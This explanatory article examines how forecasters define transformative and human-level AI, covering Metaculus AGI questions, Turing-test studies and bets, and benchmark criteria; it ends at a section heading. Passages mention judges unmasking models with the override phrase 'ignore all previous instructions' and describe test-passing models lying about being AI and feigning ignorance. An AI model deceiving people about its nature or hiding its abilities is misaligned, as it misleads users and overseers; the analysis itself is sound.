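# How forecasters define transformative and human-expert-level AI: the Direct Approach, the Metaculus questions and what they measure

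## What do "transformative AI" and "human-expert-level AI" mean?

Transformative AI and human-expert-level AI are two of the thresholds forecasters use to estimate how soon AI will become very powerful. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effect on the world, which must be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Human-expert-level AI is defined by its ability to do a task at least as well as a trained human expert. Neither term has an agreed test, so forecasters have to choose one before they can estimate a date. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology can therefore give dates decades apart, because they are predicting different events.

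Metaculus and Epoch AI have been especially influential in supplying tests. Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can forecast the answers to published questions. It combines the forecasts into a running estimate and scores the forecasters once the outcome is known. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies the trends behind AI progress. In February 2023, according to *Now this is forecasting* by the research group Convergence Analysis, Epoch published a report that uses scaling laws (fitted formulas that give a model's prediction error from its size and its amount of training data) to predict when AI will reach human-level performance and become transformative. Epoch calls this method the Direct Approach. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the report, also wrote several of the Metaculus questions, including *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), so the two sets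 of definitions are not entirely independent.

Even on one website, forecast dates can be decades apart. In late October 2025, the Metaculus estimate for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), by a user named Anthony, was October 2027, and the estimate for a stricter companion question was June 2033. That same autumn, the estimate for *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) of its earlier peak was January 2055, and the estimate for a similar question about world energy use was August 2073. Some of the difference may come from who answered, since about 1,700 people had forecast the first question and only 40 the one on energy. But the earliest and latest dates could both be right without AI stalling in the 2030s, because a system could pass a list of exams long before the world economy grows by 30% in a year.

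Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. In *The AI expectations gap*, a study published by the AI company Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's staff the same questions. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. "Nobel-level" is imprecise, but a difference that large looks like a real disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

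### Defining AI by its effect

Transformative AI usually means AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority.

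Karnofsky was thinking as a funder, who wants to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. He therefore started from the biggest changes in history and asked whether AI could match them. For that purpose, an AI doesn't need human-like consciousness or even most human skills. He wrote that AI could be transformative "despite lacking many abilities humans have". One of his examples was a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Such a system might be useless in most jobs.

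Karnofsky thought that this definition left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that later gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
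- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

The condition about jobs tests a system's ability rather than its effect, since a company could meet it with a system it never sold to anyone. Karnofsky thus returned to an ability test when he tried to make the idea concrete. He acknowledged that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, but he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

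Other sources give reasons to focus on AI's effects that don't depend on his wording. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticises terms such as "human-level AI" and AGI (artificial general intelligence, broad ability at human level) because they all imply that human-like or very general systems deserve most of the concern. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett similarly argued that a collection of narrow programs could plausibly change the world drastically before any single general system arrives. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that human-level machine intelligence has to outperform humans at all tasks, while transformative AI may only complement them at some.

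People disagree about how big the effect has to be. According to *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use the term for changes on the scale of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and others only for something like the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who encounter its definition misunderstand it, partly because it sounds like the "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. To make the scale clear, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

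It's also unclear which date counts as the arrival of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy suggested that the impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, even though most of it came later. Two forecasters who expect the same events could give different years if one dates transformative AI to when the change becomes inevitable and the other to when it appears in economic statistics.

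### Defining AI by its ability

"Human-level" leaves just as much open, though it sounds more concrete. Barnett complained that nobody says whether AGI must surpass all humans, the top tenth or the median human.

Survey designers have struggled for years to define human-level AI. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts for a 2014 study, republished as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They avoided the term "human-level" and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also later regretted the word "most", since it could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. Those sets are quite different because a few common jobs employ a great many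 people.

AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the same phrase with a stricter definition. Its high-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asks about the "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do any occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". In the latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers gave a 50% chance of AI reaching the first milestone by 2042 and the second by 2098, even though a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. The survey team isn't sure why the gap is so wide, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the Hungarian press report that these figures come from.

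One possible explanation is that researchers take "automation" to mean adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reads the question that way, saying that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The AI Impacts question, however, is about machines that somebody could build. If a published review can read it as a question about deployment, some respondents may well have done so too, and the 2098 figure would then be partly a forecast of something AI Impacts didn't ask about. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the forecasts for tasks, which give the earlier date, are reported far more widely than the forecasts for occupations.

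Other definitions make other choices. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its reference. Here is how the main ones compare:

| Definition | Which tasks | Which humans | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence | Most professions | A typical human | Not mentioned |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than humans |
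| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than humans |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Not mentioned |
| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Most economically valuable work | "Human level" | Not mentioned |
| Karnofsky, condition on jobs | Most full-time jobs, or over half of wages | Not specified | About the same as humans |

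A cost requirement can determine whether a system qualifies. A system that matched a typical human in most professions, but cost a thousand times as much as the human's wage, would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but neither of the AI Impacts definitions.

Even when AI is compared with experts rather than typical humans, the result still depends on the task. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* describes a project that compares models with human experts who took the same technical benchmarks in limited time. Leading models beat some of those experts, but according to the project, scoring at "Domain Expert level" does not mean that a model can replace domain experts in their actual work.

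### Forecasting questions and resolution criteria

Forecasters answer a forecasting question by estimating the probability or date of an event. People need to be able to agree afterwards on whether the event happened, so whoever writes the question also writes resolution criteria, the conditions that determine when and how it is settled.

Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* resolves after either a direct demonstration that a system meets the criteria or a "confident credible statement" by its developers that it could. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it. The question resolves to the date of the first public description of the system and its capabilities, so a lab that kept a qualifying system secret for two years would delay the answer by two years.

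The outcomes people care about are often hard to check. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, one forecaster wrote that they "actually" cared about existential risk, and added that it could arise before any system met the group's definition of AGI. The same forecaster called Barnett's question about world energy use "particularly clean", but accepted that economic impact will probably lag behind the most advanced capabilities, and that those capabilities might pose most of the risk. The question could therefore resolve too late to be of much use.

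Some questions are easy to check but give little information about AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence...* depended on an official announcement by 31 July 2026. A news search would settle that, but a government could make the announcement about a mediocre chatbot. *Long list of AI questions*, by contrast, accepts that many of its entries can't be resolved with a reasonable amount of effort. It words many of its questions around a "resolution council", a panel that would have to make a subjective judgment.

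Resolution criteria can also fail to produce an answer. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* relied on an outside contest to decide whether a machine had passed a Turing test. The question, which had five forecasters, resolved as "Ambiguous".

Criteria can also remain usable but fail to measure what they were meant to measure. On the play-money site Manifold, a user asked in *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* whether the system that settles the Metaculus question will deserve to be called AGI. The worry was that a rigid model, unable to create novel capabilities for itself, might still qualify. The worry is reasonable, though the market was tiny, so the 76% chance it gave that the question is too weak means very little.

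### Four kinds of threshold

Forecasters use roughly four kinds of threshold. The oldest is the conversation test. In an adversarial Turing test, judges try to unmask the machine while the human participants try to be recognised as human. The forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029 in autumn 2025. Some forecasters treat such a test as a stand-in for general ability. Manifold's *AGI When?*, for example, resolves based on a Turing test.

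Task lists require one system to pass several different tests. The best-known example is the Metaculus question about the first general AI system. In late October 2026, the estimate from about 1,900 forecasters was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A year earlier, the estimate was June 2033.

The Direct Approach sets its threshold by prediction error. A language model reaches the threshold when it predicts text so well that a judge would need a very long sample to tell its output from a human expert's. *Now this is forecasting* explains that the approach is "direct" because it works from measured scaling laws, whereas Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model relies on an analogy between AI systems and human brains.

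The remaining definitions are based on economic effect. One example is the Metaculus question about world GDP reaching 130% of its earlier peak. Epoch uses the same figure as one of its markers for the year of transformative AI. Cotra's measure is a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Epoch's model combines two of these kinds. It uses prediction error to estimate how much computing power a sufficiently able system would need, then assumes that transformative AI arrives in the year when somebody can train such a system. Epoch defines transformative AI mainly by economic growth, so the step from ability to effect is a big assumption, and not all forecasters share it. In autumn 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave only a 58% chance that human-level AI would be followed within 15 years by a year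 of at least 30% growth in world GDP.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gathered predictions from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran their predictions through Epoch's model, which produced a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070. When the tournament's organisers asked superforecasters directly for the probability of transformative AI by that year, they gave 3.75%. Part of the difference must come from other assumptions in Epoch's model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of definitions. But "the superforecasters' view" of transformative AI could refer to either number, so anyone quoting it needs to say which they mean.

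## What does an adversarial Turing test measure?

Alan Turing based his 1950 conversation test on a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden people, a woman and a man pretending to be her, and tries to tell which is which. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The machine's pass mark therefore depended on how well the man did. If interrogators caught the man in 80% of games, a machine would match him by fooling them in 20%.

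Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was not part of his criterion, but contest organisers seem to have turned it into a pass mark. At the 2008 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on Turing's game, a program had to convince 30% of the judges that it was human in five-minute chats. TechNewsWorld reported that one entrant, Elbot, convinced a quarter of them.

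Turing left most other details open. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) notes that he didn't specify whether the judges should be laypeople or experts, how much the players should know about each other, or what incentives they should have. Everyone who has run a test since has had to decide these details, and the choices matter so much that you learn very little from knowing only that a system passed the Turing test.

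### The five-minute experiments

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen started with an easier game, in which the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) reported that GPT-4 with its best prompt convinced judges in 49.7% of games, while real people convinced them in 66%. In a second version with five-minute chats, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They called this a pass because the judges did no better than chance on GPT-4, although the same judges were noticeably more likely to identify real people as human.

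Turing's three-player game is harder for the machine than a two-player version. The interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person, and can't call both human because exactly one of them is. In earlier three-player tests, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

The 2026 study used this harder version. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to chat with both witnesses on a split screen, then judged which one was human. The median game was eight messages long.

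Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus useful background such as recent news. Others also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This is how often interrogators picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
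|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate of 50% means the interrogators did no better than chance. With its persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so people picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Without the persona, it didn't significantly beat ELIZA in either group. The persona, a paragraph of instructions on how to act, doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing what it knew or how well it could reason.

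The undergraduates were harder to fool. They could ask about the latest slang or where to eat on campus, and they asked more questions about logic and maths.

### Longer conversations and better judges

The five-minute limit was an obvious weakness, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers and fifteen-minute games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The players exchanged nearly three times as many messages, but this didn't help the interrogators. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

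*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports 36 longer games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. The researchers expected ChatGPT to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and the spoken language differs a lot from the written one. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which counted as a pass.

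I wouldn't read too much into those durations, though.

Each participant judged one conversation while answering questions in another, and the median judge asked only five questions. The sample was also very small. A machine passes this kind of test whenever the judges fail to beat chance by a statistically significant margin, so having fewer judges makes it easier to pass. A score of 17 right and 16 wrong is compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time in a larger experiment.

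Nobody appears to have published a test with two-hour interviews and expert judges by late 2026. In May 2026, Jones and Bergen still listed expert judges and tests of an hour or more as future work.

The evidence on whether experts would do better is mixed. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at spotting the machine. In the 2026 study, knowledge of language models had no consistent effect. The participants were students and online workers who described their own knowledge, so these results may not apply to a panel of AI researchers.

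Judges' tactics may be more informative. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried either. In Finland, judges who probed for known weaknesses of language models were right more often than wrong, while the reverse was true of those who relied on linguistic cues, often colloquial Finnish. Experts would presumably favour the better tactics. However, neither team assigned tactics to its judges, so the judges who chose the better tactics may have done well because they were more skilled.

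What the judges and the human participants have in common also matters. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers often preferred a model's imitation of a particular person to that person's real replies, but seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Both groups are far too small to settle much. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

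Speech seems to make it harder for a machine to pass as human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time. The judges' advantage may not last. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests on 37 AI agents, covering conversation and tasks such as captioning images and estimating colours.

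### Four versions of the test

Forecasters and gamblers have mostly relied on stricter versions than these. The four best-known specifications differ on nearly everything:

| Version | Length and medium | Judges | Human participants | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner silver medal | Text; five minutes in 2008, 25 from 2010 | A contest panel | Hidden human operators | Fool half the judges |
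| Kapor-Kurzweil bet | Text; two hours per interview | Three, chosen by a committee | Three people the judges don't know | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of the three people |
| Barnett's test on Metaculus | Any medium that allows natural language; at least two consecutive hours | Experts on current AI and its failures | Experts on current AI and its failures | Half the judges rate the machine above at least 20% of the people |
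| Samotsvety's definition of AGI | Not specified | People trying in good faith to unmask the machine | A top-5% human with access to experts | Half the judges rate the machine above at least a third of the people |

The Loebner contest shows how organisers can make a test easier without changing the pass mark. In an early contest, they restricted both the topic and the tone of the conversations to give the programs a chance. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, written by one of the referees, calls those two rules "quite problematic". The silver medal came with $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges in text, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001), while the gold also required speech and vision. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* page shows that the silver was still on offer in 2011. Forecasters don't treat a silver-level pass as the arrival of AGI.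 In autumn 2025, 41 of them on Metaculus put the gap between the two at 1.33 years.

The bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has much more detailed rules. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and the loser's money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

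- A committee of three runs the test. Each side supplies one member, and those two choose the third.
- The committee picks three judges and three human "foils". The foils can't use machine intelligence to help them.
- Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours. With three judges and four candidates, that makes 24 hours of interviews.
- The foils and the computer try to seem as human as possible, and all of them may invent a life history.
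- Each judge decides whether each candidate is human or machine, then ranks all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).
- The computer passes if at least two judges call it human and its median rank is equal to or higher than that of at least two foils.
- A full session has at least three such trials.

Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a computer would have to communicate "at least as competently as a person". The ranking rule is slightly stricter. Ignoring ties, the computer has to finish in the top two out of four. A computer that the judges could not tell from the human foils would therefore fail half of its trials on this rule alone. Ties would help it somewhat, but an ordinary person in the computer's place would face the same odds.

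Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing a Turing test. When people credited the chatbot Eugene Goostman with passing in 2014, he rejected the claim and posted a transcript to show why. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the bet's stake at $20,000 and reports that Kurzweil expects a long period of dubious claims. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the test before 2030.

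Barnett's test has tougher judges but a lower pass mark. All the human participants and judges must be experts on contemporary AI and the ways it fails, and they must all try to make the machine lose. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. In Barnett's example there are five human participants, so the machine passes if at least half the judges wrongly name one of them as the most likely impostor. A judge guessing at random among the six candidates would pick the machine 17% of the time, so the judges could identify it 50% of the time, three times as often as chance, and it would still pass. A pass would be impressive, because it would mean that AI experts often fail to identify the machine after two hours, but it wouldn't mean that they can't tell it from a human.

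Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, made the human opponent stronger. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* defines a "top-5%" human as someone who answers a range of general and specific knowledge questions better than 95% of the population. This person can also consult experts, so judges can ask both sides hard technical questions and expect good answers. The machine therefore has to meet a higher standard, but a suspiciously expert answer no longer gives it away.

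### How much does one pass prove?

A machine can pass some of these tests by luck. Suppose it fools each judge 30% of the time, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. The chance that it fools at least two out of three is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

or about 22%. Most judges see through this machine most of the time. Yet if it gets five trials, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

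1 − (1 − 0.216)⁵ ≈ 0.70.

One success is therefore weak evidence that a machine can reliably pass.

This matters for the Kapor-Kurzweil bet because the rules require at least three trials but don't say how to combine them, so the committee's choice of method could decide the bet. Without the ranking rule, the same machine would have a 52% chance of winning the session if it needed one success in three trials, 12% if it needed two, and 1% if it needed all three.

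The judges' mistakes probably won't be independent, either. All the judges compare the same machine with the same people, so one very stilted human foil could mislead the whole panel. If the three judges always erred together, the machine would pass 30% of its trials, and its chance of passing at least one of five would rise to 83%.

With a larger panel of 20 independent judges, the same machine would fool at least half of them only about 5% of the time. Barnett's criteria don't set a minimum number of judges, and his question resolves on the first credible report of a pass. AI companies could run the test repeatedly without publishing their failures. The Metaculus administrators can reject a badly designed test, but they can't correct for failures that go unreported.

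### Passing without general ability

More trials would reduce luck, but wouldn't change what the judges ask. In the five-minute experiments, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A machine could win most of those games without anyone asking it to do anything difficult.

The persona helps because an introverted teenager has a ready excuse for short answers and for not knowing things. Evasion can also work occasionally. ELIZA has almost no knowledge, but interrogators picked it as the human in 23% of games, many of them because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

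Jones and Bergen argue that such tricks can't be the whole explanation, because in a three-party game the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it faces. This is a good reply to the view that GPT-4.5 is just a more advanced ELIZA, but it only supports the claim that GPT-4.5 is good at seeming human, which people can accept without a theory of intelligence. Jones and Bergen think the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and how badly it fits their idea of an AI. This would explain how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are. Bergen told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

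Segersven and Henttonen treat the result as a relationship between the imitator and the judges. A machine passes when its fluency exceeds the judges' ability to tell members of their group from outsiders. On this view, the same model could pass with one group and fail with another, and it could start failing later if judges learn what to look for.

Barnett's conditions would make it much harder for a machine to pass without much ability. Since all the human participants are AI experts, a machine posing as a shy nineteen-year-old who shrugs at technical questions would stand out immediately. Judges would know the jailbreaks and have two hours to catch contradictions. But they would still be looking for signs of a machine, and the quickest way to find them may be a trick that doesn't test whether it can do a scientist's job. How much ability a pass demonstrates would depend on what the judges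 asked, so the transcript would be more informative than the verdict.

### Failing despite high ability

A machine can also fail because it is too capable. The simplest problem is speed, since a witness who produces a polished answer to a hard question in two seconds is obviously not a person. Researchers therefore hide the difference. Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' messages according to their length. Segersven and Henttonen showed judges both answers at once and told ChatGPT to write about as many words as the human had.

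Knowledge is harder to hide. Some of the most accurate verdicts in the five-minute experiments came from interrogators who noticed that a witness didn't know something "that any AI should know". A machine therefore has to feign ignorance of things a person probably wouldn't know. More capable models have more knowledge to conceal, so they could find this part of the test harder.

The test also measures whether a model will lie about what it is. Jones told Dolan that it is "a game about lying for the models". Jones and Bergen point out that a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it might admit to being an AI. If a developer trained a model never to deny being an AI, however the user prompted it, that model would fail all four versions in the table even if it could do the work of every judge on the panel.

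The developer could build a special version that is willing to lie, slow down and pretend to know less than it does. But someone would have to want to do that, and then find a panel of experts with many hours to spare. The date of the first pass therefore depends partly on whether anyone organises the test. The lack of a pass so far is only weak evidence that AI lacks the ability, especially when nobody seems to have run the test.

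*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* acknowledges part of this problem. Judges might still be able to identify an AGI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable, so Samotsvety told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit" rather than literally. Each of the eight forecasters had to decide what the spirit of the test was. In January 2023, they gave an average probability of 31% that AGI would arrive by 2030.

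## What do the Metaculus questions on general AI require?

Metaculus has two much-quoted questions about general AI, which forecasters often call the weak AGI and strong AGI questions. Each defines general AI by a list of four tests that a single system must pass. The weak AGI question (number 3479) has the easier list, which includes a school maths exam and an old video game. The strong AGI question (number 5121) has a list that covers robotics and programming and includes a much harder Turing test. Metaculus still listed both questions as open on 26 October 2026.

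### The weak AGI question

The user Anthony opened the weak AGI question on 18 January 2020. In the original introduction on Metaculus, he explained that AGI is hard to define precisely and that the site already had a question about an adversarial test of human and machine intelligence. He wanted a definition "that connects more closely with established benchmarks", and he acknowledged that it set "an arguably somewhat lower bar". These are the four tests:

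| Test | What the system has to do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | Probably met |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust version, such as Winogrande | Probably met |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of that year's students, working from images of the exam pages | Probably met |
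| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn the Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Unmet: no public demonstration |

In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four requirements as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. He is probably right about what AI can do, but he cites three different models, and the question requires a single model to meet all four requirements. Some of his examples are also weaker evidence than they appear.

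Based on Jones and Bergen's experiments, a current model with a good persona would probably fool half the judges on a Loebner Prize panel, even in the contest's longer chats. But the contest no longer runs, so someone would have to decide whether another test is "of the type" that would have won a model the medal.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can only interpret with common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Winogrande is a large collection of similar problems. GPT-3 is an odd choice for this test, because its published score on Winogrande was below 80%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the criterion is probably met anyway, but a current model's score would be better evidence.

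The SAT criterion used to be much harder to verify. The original wording allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, although the system could train on other maths problems as long as they were "arguably distinct". AI companies train their models on web text that almost certainly contains more than ten old SATs, and they don't usually publish the data, so GPT-4 would probably have failed this condition whatever it scored. The 2026 version drops the limit, so a developer only has to show the model the exam pages and report a high enough score, which in 2016 was 600 points.

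### Montezuma's Revenge

The remaining test comes from Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 platform game in which an explorer collects keys and avoids skulls in an underground temple. Programs that learn by trial and error usually try random actions and repeat whatever earns points. This works badly in Montezuma's Revenge because the player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

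OpenAI had largely solved this problem before Anthony wrote his question. In 2018 it built an agent that was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, where it couldn't predict what would happen next. Willison (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Prediction-Based Rewards*, noted that it was the first such agent to exceed average human performance without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level, and occasionally all 24, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans*.

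That agent could do nothing else on the list. The 100-hour limit is also hard for such an agent to meet, because 100 hours at 60 frames per second is about 21.6 million frames, and agents that learn by trial and error have usually needed far more.

A general model, by contrast, can read about the game but may be bad at playing it. A hobbyist's test of this sort of ability, whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, found that Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The hobbyist thought that the Metaculus question had been resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the Atari-playing agent Agent57 appeared, and that it was still open only because of Montezuma's Revenge.

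More recent models are much better at learning games. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, under ARC Prize's standard set-up. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. Astra worked out the rules of each environment and wrote them down in its own shorthand. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But a low action count is weak evidence that a model can time its moves precisely, as Montezuma's Revenge requires when the explorer has to jump over a skull.

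Pausing the game while the model thinks avoids the timing problem. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze used this method to get Astra to finish the puzzle game Portal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the full run took about 24 hours, but the video is about two hours long with the pauses removed. Besides screenshots, the model received the character's position, which Anthony's criterion wouldn't allow.

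If the same method were used on Montezuma's Revenge, people could reasonably disagree about how to count the 100 hours. The criterion refers to "the equivalent of" real-time play, which suggests counting only the time when the game is moving. If pauses counted too, and the model paused for the same share of the time as in Portal, 100 hours would include only about eight hours of play.

It's also unclear what counts as "learning" the game. People have been publishing maps and walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge for decades, and a language model's training data probably includes many of them. Anthony originally limited how many SAT exams a system could have seen, but he didn't limit Atari guides. A model that followed a memorised map through all 24 rooms would arguably satisfy the wording without learning much from its own play.

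Astra or a similar model could plausibly pass this test now. But nobody appears to have published a run that meets the conditions, so the criterion is still unmet for this question.

### The strong AGI question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, seven months after the weak AGI question. The tests are harder, and two of them would take a good deal of organising:

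| Test | What the system has to do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can send text, images and audio files | Unmet: no public test |
| Robotics | Autonomously assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent, from human-readable instructions | Unmet: no public demonstration |
| Exam questions | Average at least 90% across all the subjects in MMLU | Probably met |
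| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS with its first answer | Plausible, but not established |

The fullest copy of the criteria is on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market that resolves the same way as the Metaculus question. In the Turing test, judges have to ask "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the human participants. Since everyone can send files, a judge could ask for a voice message or a photo of the view from the window, and the machine would have to produce one that matches its story.

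The criterion leaves out a lot that Barnett's version of the test specifies. It sets no pass mark and doesn't require the judges or human participants to be experts. Metaculus administrators have to decide whether the test was well designed. The system must pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough, so a machine could pass by luck, as in the other versions of the Turing test.

The robotics test requires a system to assemble a 1:8 model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979, by following instructions without help. The model is roughly half a metre long and has many small parts. The system can use any "appropriate actuators", so its developers could build special hands for the job. As with the Turing test, one demonstration is enough.

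As of late 2026, nobody appears to have shown a robot doing this or anything clearly equivalent. The lack of a demonstration doesn't show how far away the capability is, because a company that only makes software would need to buy or build a robot before it could try, and a robotics company would probably rather demonstrate something customers will pay for.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions that Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues published in 2020. It covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics. AI systems have probably already passed this test. Google reported an average of 90% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, although this involved sampling many answers to each question, and models have improved a great deal since.

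APPS is a collection of programming problems that Hendrycks also helped create. The criterion uses "top-1 strict accuracy". "Strict" means a program must pass every test case for a problem to get any credit. "Top-1" means only the first answer counts. Without this rule, a model could write 100 programs and submit the best one.

Current models write far better code than the models of 2020, so they could plausibly score 90% on APPS, but that doesn't establish that they have. The score also depends on the quality of the test cases. If more than a tenth of the problems had tests that rejected correct programs, even a perfect programmer would fail this criterion.

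### Which humans could pass?

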